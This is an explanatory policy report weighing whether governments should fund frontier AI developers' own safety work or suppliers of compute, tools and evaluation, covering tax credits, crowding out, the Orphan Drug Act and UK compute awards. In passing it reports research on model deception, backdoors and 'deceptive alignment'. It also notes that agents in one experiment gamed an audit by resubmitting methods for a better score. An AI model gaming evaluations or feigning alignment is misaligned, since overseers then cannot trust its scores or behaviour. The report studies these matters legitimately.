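# Public funding for AI safety research: frontier developers or suppliers of compute, tools and evaluation

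## The funding choice and the economics behind it

Public funding for AI safety research is money, or resources such as computing time, that governments provide for studying how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Governments can fund frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models, to do more safety work than they otherwise would. They can instead fund suppliers, the commercial and non-commercial organisations that provide safety research with chips, cloud time, software for looking inside models, and the tests and facilities that measure what models do. Some people think governments should subsidise neither group.

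### What safety research is and who does it

Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its makers and users intend. Their best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and researchers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The researchers then adjust the first model until the second model scores its answers highly.

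Interpretability research examines the computation inside a model. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues began publishing studies of "circuits", small groups of connected artificial neurons that together do one job, such as detecting a curve in an image. Evaluation research measures what a model can do and what it tends to do. Megan Kinniment and colleagues, for example, gave AI agents the kind of practical tasks a system would have to master to operate without its owners. Security research studies how an attacker could corrupt, steal or misuse a model. This includes searching for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a particular input appears. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls designing tests for backdoors an open research problem.

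These fields are young. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, dates the serious study of neural circuits to Cammarata's work and the testing of models for dangerous capabilities to Kinniment's work, which appeared in December 2023.

Developers employ their own safety teams. Universities and non-profit groups such as METR, which tests how well AI agents perform long tasks, do much of the other safety research. Governments have also set up testing bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and examines some leading models before release. Its American counterpart is a small division of the Commerce Department called CAISSI (until recently CAISI).

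### The supply chain

Companies such as Nvidia design the chips used to train models, and specialised manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Cloud companies buy the chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out computing time. Toolmakers write the software researchers use to run experiments, inspect models and build tests. Frontier developers combine all of this with data and staff to produce a model. Evaluators then test the model, either before release if the developer gives them access, or afterwards as ordinary customers.

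Economists call making inputs upstream work, and using those inputs to make the final product, here the AI model, downstream work. Evaluation fits this scheme a little awkwardly because an evaluator examines a finished model. Evaluators count as suppliers here because the test sets and software they build are inputs that developers and other researchers can reuse.

Some companies are both developers and suppliers. Google designs its own AI chips, sells cloud time and trains the Gemini models. Nvidia, whose main business is chips, also releases models under the name Nemotron. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200m in model credits, which are rights to use their models without paying, to a new British laboratory for AI and biological threats. If a government gives researchers money for cloud time,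 they may spend it with Google, which would turn a subsidy meant for suppliers into revenue for a frontier developer. A workable rule therefore has to name the activity that the government is paying for, not just the company.

### Why economists expect too little of it

A company rarely keeps all the value of its research. Rivals copy the method, customers get a better product than they paid for, and outside researchers build on the result. Economists use "spillover" for a benefit to people who did not pay for the research, and "appropriability" for the share of the value that the firm keeps.

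Suppose a study would cost a developer £10m and bring society £40m of benefit, mostly by preventing accidents at other companies. If the developer kept 15% of that benefit, or £6m, it would lose £4m by doing the study, even though society would gain £30m net. In general, if *B* is the total benefit, *C* the cost and *a* the share of the benefit that the firm keeps, the project is worth doing whenever *B* is greater than *C*, but a firm that cares only about profit goes ahead only when *aB* is greater than *C*. Such firms skip projects that meet the first condition but not the second, and a subsidy is supposed to get those projects done.

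Some features of safety research lower *a*. According to Trout, economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets such as algorithms than from other assets, and most safety research produces knowledge of that kind. A developer must also pay for a discovery before anybody knows whether it will work, while a rival can wait and adopt the result. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe the extreme case, a public good, which nobody can stop others from using and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Companies and states then have a reason to free-ride, letting others pay for safety while they enjoy the benefit. A developer could raise its share by keeping a technique secret, but its rivals' models would then stay as dangerous as before.

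Harm to people outside the transaction is a separate problem that would remain even if rivals copied nothing. Customers can stop paying for a model they find unreliable, but if somebody uses a model to make a pathogen, the people who fall ill may never have been customers, and the developer loses no sale by having ignored the risk. Courts can make the developer pay, but only up to what it owns. Trout finds it very implausible that the largest listed technology companies would be unable to pay a $20bn liability, but entirely plausible that many of the start-ups would be. He nevertheless thinks limited assets matter less than the race for market share, in which a precaution against a rare disaster brings no reliable advantage.

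Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the whole American nuclear industry faced a backlash from the public and regulators, and the operators responded by creating an institute to inspect one another's plants. If an AI company neglected safety, its competitors would likewise bear part of the harm.

These arguments apply to only some safety research. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, which annoys customers and keeps the models out of high-stakes work such as core banking, so whoever solves the problem will sell more. Trout expects companies to invest heavily in solving it without help, and notes that they have already done extensive work to refine learning from human feedback. The case for public money is strongest for exploratory work and for work on rare, very large accidents.

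As evidence that developers neglect such work, Trout cites press reports of hurried safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team studying how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority or much more. When the question included biased AI decisions among its examples of safety research, about the same share wanted higher priority overall, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that respondents see catastrophic risk as the neglected part, but a change of wording is weak support for that conclusion. The survey covers the opinions of people in the field, some of whom would receive the extra money, and does not estimate the size of the shortfall. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, and he argues for compulsory insurance as a partial remedy, though he also considers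 public grants essential.

### Additionality and crowding out

A subsidy will not necessarily fill a shortfall in private research. Additionality is the research that happens only because of the public money. Crowding out occurs when public money replaces private spending.

Suppose a developer plans to spend £100m on safety research next year and a government gives it £20m for the same purpose. If total spending rises to £120m, all £20m of the grant is additional. If the developer moves £15m of its own money to product development, the total is £105m. The government has then paid £20m for £5m of extra research and crowded out £15m of the developer's own spending. The total could also rise to £130m, perhaps because the grant paid for equipment that made further projects worthwhile. Economists call this crowding in.

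An auditor who checks the receipts will not be able to tell the three cases apart, because in each one the developer can show £20m of real safety research labelled as government-funded. Telling them apart requires knowing that the company would have spent £100m without the subsidy, and nobody can observe that directly once the subsidy exists.

When governments advertise private contributions, they may be counting money that companies would have spent anyway. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the British government described a research programme that aims to "crowd in" £1.5bn of private spending with £500m of public money, or three private pounds for each public pound. If the companies would have spent £1bn of that without the programme, it will have drawn out only £500m, or one private pound for each public pound.

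### The instruments

Governments can deliver a subsidy in several forms, which differ in who chooses the research and who bears the loss if it fails.

- Grant: the government pays for research that the applicant has proposed. The Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute leads, offers UK government grants of up to £1m.
- Contract: the government specifies the research that it wants and pays somebody to carry it out. It has more control than with a grant, but officials must know what to ask for.
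- Tax credit: a company deducts part of its research spending from its tax bill and picks the projects itself. One proposal for AI safety sets the rate at 25%.
- In-kind compute: researchers receive computing time in place of cash. The UK government plans to spend over £1bn to make its AI Research Resource, a national pool of computers for researchers, 20 times larger by 2030.
- Procurement: the government buys a product or service for its own use, and the prospect of the sale gives firms a reason to develop it. HM Treasury has added £60m to a scheme of this kind, which covers AI security and assurance along with health and care.
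- Prize: the government pays whoever solves a stated problem. Britain's new £15m AI Challenge Prize will begin with health, so it is an example of the form and has little to do with safety.
- Advance market commitment: the government promises to buy a product that meets a specification before the product exists. The nearest current example is in chips. A minister told the House of Lords, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records, that Britain's AI hardware plan includes up to £400m to purchase new types of chips.

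If research funded by a grant or a contract fails, the public usually loses the money. Under a prize or an advance commitment, the researchers bear that loss, but the buyer needs a test of success that both sides accept. Such a test is easier to write for the speed of a chip than for the safety of a model.

### Public and private budgets

Before October 2026, the AI Security Institute gave its funding as £66m a year. That month, HM Treasury announced an additional £120m for it but did not specify the period this would cover. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's allocation at $10m a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Institute for Progress counts about $15m for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. The White House requested $27m for 2027. The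 Institute for Progress estimates that the centre would need $84m a year to do everything the government's AI plan assigns to it, and that it would receive $850m if the United States spent the same fraction of its total budget as Britain does.

Congress may raise the centre's funding to $100m a year from 2027 to 2029. House Republicans hope to pass a bill containing this increase before the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

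These sums leave out safety research that other agencies and universities pay for, and they include non-research work such as briefing officials and negotiating standards. The sums are still small compared with what governments spend on AI for other purposes. The United States has pledged $5bn to promote AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Companies have added $2.5bn in computing time, access to models and similar contributions, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In June, British ministers set out a £1.1bn hardware plan (UK government, *A decisive shift to power British AI*). Suppliers of chips and computing therefore already receive a good deal of public money, for reasons of industrial policy and science.

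Private spending is even larger, though the published data on it are poor. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5bn on research and development in 2024, more than half of its total budget and about one and a half times its revenue. That is about 500 times the yearly allocation of the American centre and roughly 60 times the budget of the British one. Trout expected such spending to keep rising.

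The comparison is between a company's entire research spending and the budgets of public bodies that work on safety, because developers publish very little about their safety budgets. The OpenAI estimate covers salaries, data, and computing for training and research. If 1% of that went to safety, the company spent $50m, which is less than the British institute spends, whereas 10% would be $500m, several times more than the institute. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer, so a government that subsidised the company would have no baseline for judging how much safety research its money added.

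### Four positions and three questions

People who accept that the market supplies too little safety research still disagree about the remedy. Some would fund frontier developers' own safety work, some would fund computing power and hardware, and others would fund interpretability tools and evaluation. A fourth group thinks governments should subsidise neither developers nor suppliers, and should rely instead on independent research, on rules, or on making the companies pay.

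The choice between funding developers and funding suppliers raises three questions. Does public money add research, or does it replace what companies would have spent anyway? Do the results reach rival developers and independent researchers, or do they stay with the recipient? Does the subsidy pay for safety or capability? Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, and that others can't be carried out without capable systems.

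## The case for funding developers' own safety work

Some safety research needs a model that only its developer can use so far. Developers keep checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training, and they can change how the training continues. They also have the computing power to repeat the training and employ many of the people who understand it. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel argues that it is critical for the leading developers to do more of the research because they have money, expertise and access to the newest systems. He wrote for an American advocacy group that wants the government to bear part of the cost.

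### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

An experiment at Anthropic illustrates what this access allows. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in an early checkpoint of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. These included deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release.

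Sonnet 5 could write new training examples but could not change the training method. After each attempt, Petri, an automated auditing tool, placed the retrained model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour and scored how it acted. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the ten failures significantly worse. They also rejected attempts that made the model refuse more harmless requests or detect more often that it was being tested.

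In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one scored 65% on the audit, while the released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. That solution used around 2,400 training examples, whereas the makers of the open models Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons between answers. The result is a little less impressive than it looks, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on that same audit. Chen and colleagues also warn that the result covers ten failures, not alignment in general.

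No university could have run this experiment, because Anthropic had not released the checkpoint, but a university could have done most of the work the paper describes. In the main experiments, agents running on the released version of Opus 4.8 retrained small models that anybody can download. Five agents worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours, and each training run took about half an hour on one Nvidia chip. At the paper's figure of $4 an hour per agent for Opus 4.8, the agents cost at most $960 for each kind of misbehaviour, not including the hire of the chips.

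The best methods from these cheaper experiments reduced all ten failures, including on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas, although the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

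The paper therefore supports the argument from access for one important kind of research, correcting a new model before release, but weakens it for much of the rest. The developers' advantage may grow, however. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI agent works on a task for days, so researchers would need many long, expensive runs to study them. Few organisations outside the frontier developers could afford those runs.

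Developers can also put a finding to use quickly. If Anthropic's own staff discover a useful set of training examples, they can add it to the next model. Outside researchers with the same discovery have to publish it, persuade each developer to try it, and hope it works on models they have never seen. But a developer can keep the finding to itself, and its staff have an interest in reporting that their own model is safe.

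### Why a rich company might respond

A subsidy for safety work could change what frontier developers do, even though they already spend billions on research. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that these companies have enough money but allocate too little of it to safety. A subsidy makes safety work cheaper relative to the other projects that need engineers and chips, so it can affect how a research director assigns them even if it is tiny compared with the company's total budget.

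How often a subsidy would shift computing time to safety work depends on what else the company could do with the chips. Suppose a block of computing time costs $100 and the product team expects to earn $150 from it. The safety team will get the time only if its work is worth at least $150 to the company. A subsidy of 25% of the cost would lower this threshold to $125. If chips were so scarce that the product team expected to earn $400, the safety team's work would still need to be worth $375. The subsidy changes the decision only when the safety work is worth slightly less to the company than the product work, which may not happen often when developers are racing each other.

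OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling superhuman systems, is the standard example of how a safety team can lose contests for computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. According to Arbel, the team ended up with only 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the promise, and both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

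These percentages may not be shares of the same total. The promise covered the chips OpenAI had secured by 2023. If the lower figure is a share of everything the company had acquired by 2024, part of the gap comes from growth in its total compute. Leike's complaint suggests that his team was short of compute either way.

People who favour a subsidy cite this episode as evidence that commercial pressure deprives safety research of resources, even where a company has publicly committed to it. But the episode also gives governments a reason to distrust developers. OpenAI had the chips and chose to use them for something else, and it might do the same with a public grant. A tax credit offers some protection because the government pays only after the company has spent the money, but officials must be able to identify safety spending in the company's accounts.

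A credit that every developer can claim also means the government doesn't have to choose which one to support. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) models an AI race and finds that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm.

### What governments already pay for

The US government already bears part of the cost of developers' safety research through tax rules that apply to all kinds of research. Since 2025, companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of domestic research from their taxable income in the year they incur it, as the Joint Economic Committee's *Putting Innovation at the Center of Pro-Growth Tax Policy* (2026) explains. From 2022 through 2024, they had to spread the deduction over five years. Companies can also claim a research tax credit, which Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for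 AI companies* puts at up to 20% of qualifying spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method.

The Joint Economic Committee estimates that for a large, profitable American company these rules amount to a subsidy of about 7 cents per dollar of research. The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 16 cents. A loss-making company can carry unused credits forward for 20 years.

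None of this encourages a developer to choose safety over capability, because the rules make both kinds of research cheaper by the same proportion. The same would be true of a change OpenAI requested from the Treasury in June 2026. Companies can claim the general credit for computers they rent, but not if they are the "primary user" of the machine, and AI companies often reserve large amounts of capacity for themselves. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) argues that the rule should be looser because a company can reserve capacity without really owning the machines. If the Treasury agreed, safety teams would benefit, but most of the money would go to capability research, which uses most of the computing.

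A government department that buys access to a chatbot is paying for a service rather than funding safety research, and the developer can spend the profit as it likes. Arbel suggests that the government could give priority to companies with good safety records when it buys AI. This might encourage companies to do more safety research, but the payment would still be for the product. The model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to Britain's new laboratory go the other way, from the companies to publicly supported researchers.

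### A 25% credit for safety research

A tax credit restricted to safety research would make that research cheaper relative to developers' other research. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from March 2025, proposes a rate of 25%. It was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group for which Haykel wrote his explanation. According to Axios, the group asked Republicans in Congress, who had virtually no appetite for new rules on AI, to include the credit in that year's budget bill. The Joint Economic Committee's summary of what the resulting law did for innovation does not list such a credit.

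To claim the credit, a developer would have to meet three conditions:

- It must spend more on qualifying research than it did in the previous year.
- It must publish the findings, except for details that would create a security risk.
- It must maintain a public "responsible scaling policy", which explains how it assesses the risks of its models and what safeguards it uses. Haykel adds that the policy should state what the company will do if a model crosses a particular threshold of dangerous capability.

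The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme with advice from bodies such as the national standards institute. It would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

The memo's eight kinds of qualifying research include alignment, interpretability and protection against attackers, but also data privacy, fairness, governance and "human-AI collaboration". Business customers already demand some of this work, and a broad credit may do little for research on rare, very large accidents, which needs public money most.

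Suppose a developer is considering two projects that cost $10m each. The first would make its chatbot leak less private data and would be worth $9m to the company in extra sales. The second would study a rare kind of catastrophe and would be worth $6m to the company, though far more to everybody else. Without a subsidy, the company would do neither. With a $2.5m credit for each, it would make $1.5m on the first but still lose $1.5m on the second, so it would do only the first. The duty to publish could make both less attractive, since rivals would get the results for free.

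This example also shows a limit to the usual argument for credits over grants. The Joint Economic Committee, in a chapter giving the views of its chairman, David Schweikert, argues that companies know better than officials which projects are promising, and that a credit lets them act on this knowledge. That is persuasive for ordinary research. But companies know most about which projects will make them money, and these are not necessarily the ones that make AI safer for other people.

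A developer must also owe tax before it can use an ordinary credit. If it makes losses for five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, a credit of 25 cents is worth about 15.5 cents today. Haykel suggests letting such companies take the credit in cash or transfer it to others. Schweikert objects to cash credits in general because he wants to support only companies that expect to make a profit one day.

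### What the credit would buy

Americans for Responsible Innovation does not make clear whether its 25% credit would apply to all of a developer's spending on safety research or only to the increase over the previous year. Its memo offers the credit for "qualifying investments" and requires that investments exceed the previous year's, which fits both readings. A developer whose spending rose from 100 to 110 would receive 27.5 under the first reading and 2.5 under the second.

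If the credit applies to all of a company's research spending once it passes its baseline, the Treasury pays 27.5 for at most 10 of new research. A company that raised its spending from 100 to 101 would collect 25.25 for one unit of extra research, while one that stayed at 100 would get nothing.

If the credit applies only to the excess, the Treasury pays 2.5, which looks like much better value. The trouble is that this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. An extra dollar of research now earns the company 25 cents, but it also raises the baseline by a dollar, so next year's credit is 25 cents smaller. At a discount rate of 10%, the loss is worth 22.7 cents today, which leaves a net incentive of about 2.3 cents per dollar. In general, for a credit rate *c* and a discount rate *r*, the net incentive is

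*c* − *c*/(1 + *r*) = *cr*/(1 + *r*).

A company that permanently raises its spending by a dollar a year gets 25 cents in the first year and nothing after that. The present value of its extra spending is $11, so it again gets about 2.3 cents per dollar.

This assumes that the company expects to qualify every year. If it does not, it can gain by shifting spending between years. A developer that alternates between spending 100 and 140 would earn a credit of 10 every second year, while one that spends a steady 120 would earn nothing for the same average amount of research.

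Other baselines are possible. RAPS (2017), a society for specialists in medical regulation, reported that the US Senate proposed reducing a tax credit for research on rare diseases by paying only for spending above half of a company's average over the previous three years. Under this formula, an extra dollar of spending raises the baseline by about 17 cents in each of the next three years. For a developer with average spending of 100, the formula at a rate of 25% compares with the two readings of the memo as follows.

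| What the 25% applies to | Credit when spending rises from 100 to 110 | Net incentive per extra dollar |
|---|---:|---:|
| All spending, once it exceeds last year's | 27.5 | 25 cents |
| Only the excess over last year's | 2.5 | 2.3 cents |
| The excess over half of the three-year average | 15 | 14.6 cents |

The first and third rules give the company a strong reason to do more research, but the government also pays for much of what the company was already doing. The second rule costs the government little but achieves little. Under every rule, a company that had already planned to raise its spending from 100 to 110 receives the credit without changing its plans. This could happen often, because developers' research budgets have been growing fast.

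Haykel gives an example that seems to favour the first reading. A developer with $1bn of income spends $40m on qualifying research, and Haykel applies the 25% to the full $40m to reach $10m. But he then describes the $10m as income on which the company would pay no tax. That would save the company $2.1m at the federal rate of 21%, whereas a $10m credit would cut its tax bill by $10m. Congress would have to settle both this and the baseline before anyone could say what the scheme would cost.

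### Rewards for buyers and penalties for accidents

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, two professors at the University of Alabama, propose a more ambitious plan. They say AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. They want to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, and they think the tax system can do this while American politicians are reluctant to regulate. Their plan combines a research credit, a credit for people who buy safe AI, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers.

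According to Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, an earlier draft would have let companies claim the research credit for expenses that officials can verify, such as alignment research, interpretability, tests against attackers and staff training in secure design. The government would begin with broad categories and refine them as the field matured. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accepted that nobody can yet measure safety spending precisely, but thought that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability.

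Under the consumer credit, people and businesses would pay less tax if they bought AI that met an official safety standard. Arbel gives the example of a 10% credit on each token, the fragment of text that developers charge for. The credit would give a company choosing between two similar models a reason to buy the certified one, and foreign developers who wanted American customers a reason to qualify. He compares this with tax breaks for efficient appliances, which he says changed how Korean and Japanese manufacturers designed their products.

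The appliance comparison is imperfect because AI safety is harder to measure than a refrigerator's electricity use. Arbel wants the certificate to cover properties such as resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing different goals. He would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. The credit's cost would also depend on sales rather than research. If Americans bought $10bn of certified AI in a year, a 10% credit would cost up to $1bn, even if the developers had done no additional safety work.

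Under recapture, a developer would have to return its tax benefits if one of its systems later caused a serious failure. The draft that Narotzki reviewed would also impose a tax surcharge on companies for preventable risks, and the government would spend the proceeds on independent safety research and better tests. The proposal is therefore not purely a subsidy for developers.

The threat of repayment may be fairly weak by itself. If a developer has claimed $100m and sees a 1% chance of a failure that would trigger recapture, its expected loss is $1m. A company that went bankrupt after a disaster might repay nothing. Recapture could even discourage companies from reporting accidents. The surcharges might be large enough to matter, but they bring back the political difficulty the tax approach was meant to avoid, and the draft anticipated lobbying against them. It also conceded that tax officials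 may lack the expertise to judge AI safety claims and that developers could move abroad.

### The Orphan Drug Act

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act, which Congress passed in 1983 to encourage research on rare diseases. Companies had marketed only ten drugs for such diseases in the previous decade. The Act gave them a tax credit worth 50% of the cost of clinical trials and seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. Hundreds of new drugs followed. Arbel stresses that drug companies were already rich, so the credit changed where they put their money.

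At first the Act had little effect. A company could claim the credit only by showing that a drug would be unprofitable, which was difficult and expensive. In 1984 Congress replaced this test with a simpler requirement that the disease affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Safety research has no similar number that an official could check.

Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, estimated the Act's effect by comparing trials for rare diseases with trials for uncommon diseases not rare enough to qualify, before and after 1983. If trials rose more for the first group, the Act was the likely cause. He found that the Act raised the yearly number of new trials for established rare diseases by 68% on average. The increase lasted for the more common of these diseases. For the rarest, it came only in the first years after the Act, probably because companies were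 finishing drugs they had previously shelved.

This is good evidence that a subsidy can redirect the research of wealthy companies, though it was not especially cheap. For every 100 trials that would have happened without the Act, there were 168 with it, and the government offered to pay half the cost of all 168. If every trial cost the same and qualified for the credit, the government spent the cost of 84 trials to get 68 more.

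Yin also found that companies divided common diseases into smaller ones, each with fewer than 200,000 patients, so that each counted as rare. They obtained approval for a drug against one of these, then sold it to many of the other patients as well. He estimated that about 25% of the trials the Act generated were of this kind. For at least 10%, the company had relabelled a trial it would have run anyway.

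Later changes to the tax credit make it harder to say how much it contributed to the success. Congress halved the rate to 25% from 2018, which it expected to save $32.5bn over ten years, according to RAPS. An opinion piece in the medical marketing magazine MM+M cited a forecast that investment in rare diseases would fall by a third if the credit were abolished. But the drug developers and scholars interviewed for BioCentury's *Not so bad* expected the cut to do little harm, because companies could still charge high prices and had other, stronger incentives. In a master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, Yang (2022) found fewer drug candidates in development after the cut, which is at most weak evidence that the cut mattered. Some members of Congress want to restore the 50% rate through *Cameron's Law*, a bill summarised by LegiList.

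Researchers disagree about the other incentives too. Rogoyski argues in *The Orphan Drug Act and the Myth of the Exclusivity Incentive* that ordinary patents, not the Act's seven years of protection, drove the development of these drugs. Yin also thought this protection added little for drugs that already had patents.

Many of the drugs turned out to be very profitable. *When orphan drugs are blockbusters*, in Endpoints News, reported on a review of 315 drugs from 2008 to 2016. Those first approved for a rare disease had median sales of $719m over five years, compared with $812m for the others. The researchers wanted companies to repay the credit on the most successful drugs. One Percent Steps' *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act Saves 1.5% of Total Drug Spending* (2021) similarly proposes that a company return the money if a drug earns so much that the company would have developed it without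 help. Eyal-Cohen, who also publishes as Eyal (2026), is writing a paper about clawing back this "windfall". Such a rule would recover subsidies that added no research, whereas the recapture in the AI plan penalizes developers for accidents.

A company that completes an orphan drug can sell it, often at a high price and with a patent to keep rivals away, so the credit added to an incentive that expected sales already provided. A safety finding may have no market, and Americans for Responsible Innovation would require its discoverer to publish it. A 25% credit would therefore have to provide more of the incentive than the 50% credit did for drugs.

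### The risk of relabelling

Arbel thinks the most serious objection to a safety subsidy is that developers could relabel capability research as safety research. He acknowledges that models often score better on safety tests simply because they have become more capable, which makes the two kinds of research hard to separate. But he doubts that developers would abuse the credit. He argues that they already have enough incentive to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes and risk their reputations for a modest subsidy. He and Eyal-Cohen also propose outside attestation and audits.

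His reply best answers the fear that a developer would secretly spend safety funding on a new capability project. A developer with billions to invest has little need to do that, and can gain more easily by claiming the credit for work already in its budget. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model both safer and more useful, and a developer could describe its whole cost as alignment research without changing any experiments. Drug companies were also rich and had reputations to protect, yet Yin estimates that they relabelled at least a tenth of the trials that the Orphan Drug Act appeared to produce. They had to persuade a regulator that each disease was rare, whereas an AI developer would only need to persuade an auditor that feedback training, which does partly serve safety, counts as safety research.

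## The case for funding compute and hardware

A government that funds computing power can give computer time to projects it has already assessed, and the computer's operators can see how much each project uses. The government doesn't need to work out which part of a developer's budget is safety research. Most of the researchers who would benefit work outside the frontier developers. Supporters argue that these researchers lack machines large enough to study big models, that many projects can share one computer, and that some safety features will work only if designers build them into chips.

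### What outside researchers need

To look inside a model, a researcher has to load its parameters, the numbers set during training, into the memory of one or more chips. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so holding it requires nine chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Retraining the whole model takes far more memory, because the usual method also stores corrections and running averages for every parameter. At 16 bytes per parameter, it requires 6.4 terabytes, or 67 chips, before counting the memory for the training examples.

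Few university groups own that many chips, and a group that did would leave them idle while it planned experiments or wrote up results. On a national computer, others can use the chips during that time.

However, chips alone don't give outsiders access to the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models secret, so outside researchers can't run those models on their own chips, no matter how many they have. Public compute mostly helps people study open models, which anyone can download, though some researchers can also use hosted platforms that run a model for them. Much useful work, such as Anthropic's experiments on small models, needs only a few chips.

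### How researchers get public computing time

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI, a computer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Cambridge has Dawn, with 1,024 Intel chips, and the newer Zenith, which the University of Cambridge built with AMD, Dell and Intel. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts public investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at about £350m by 2030.

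AIRR measures its awards in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is one of these chips working for one hour. If every chip in Isambard-AI ran without a break, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. An award works as follows:

1. The applicant chooses an access route and plans a project that will take place in Britain and aims to benefit the country.
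2. The applicant asks for a number of GPU-hours through an online portal.
3. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, awards the time. It must follow the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which restricts public support that could distort competition.
4. The researchers run their work before the award expires. On the largest awards, quotas limit how quickly they can use the hours.

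Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes. The last column below converts the largest award on each route into the number of chips it would keep in use for the whole period.

| Route | Who or what it is for | Largest award | Period | Chips running non-stop |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gateway | New users and tests of methods | 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 9 |
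| AI Open Access | AI for science | 1.4 million GPU-hours | 12 months | 160 |

Even a Gateway award, the smallest of these, would be enough for about 20,000 of the half-hour training runs in Anthropic's small-model experiments. Isambard-AI could in theory support more than 4,700 Gateway awards in a year. But five chips can't hold the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above at full size, so a group that wanted to retrain it would need something closer to an AI Open Access award.

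Safety researchers may struggle to get time on the UK's public supercomputers. The UK government's *AI Open Access call* has a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Isambard's examples of the call's priorities include materials, nuclear fusion, medicine and quantum technology, but not safety. Another route, which closed in January 2026, offered up to 150,000 GPU-hours for projects that would "expand AI capabilities", according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*.

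The government's guidance doesn't give the share of AIRR's time that goes to safety, which is a little surprising because safety was one of the reasons for building it. The procurement notice for Isambard-AI, reproduced in Tussell's *Isambard-AI*, described the machine as support for the government's "Frontier AI safety taskforce", which became the AI Security Institute.

Safety projects also compete with other users. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, well over a year's output from Isambard-AI. Applicants don't pay for the time, so some probably asked for more than they needed. The government has responded by doubling the time reserved for start-ups backed by its Sovereign AI Fund. It could reserve time for safety research in the same way.

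The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profits. A researcher submits a short proposal and names the systems that would suit it. If reviewers approve the project, the researcher receives time on a federal supercomputer, or cloud credits and model access from one of the companies. The pilot's first call for proposals gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, alongside uses of AI in health and the environment. Because the pilot relies partly on donations, companies have some influence over which machines and models researchers can use.

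### What Nvidia's pledge is worth

In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing time that it valued at $250m, spread evenly over five years. The time is for research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Most of it will go to the wider community of safety and security researchers. The rest will support three university groups:

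- BOLD, a laboratory led by Oxford, which works on AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people.
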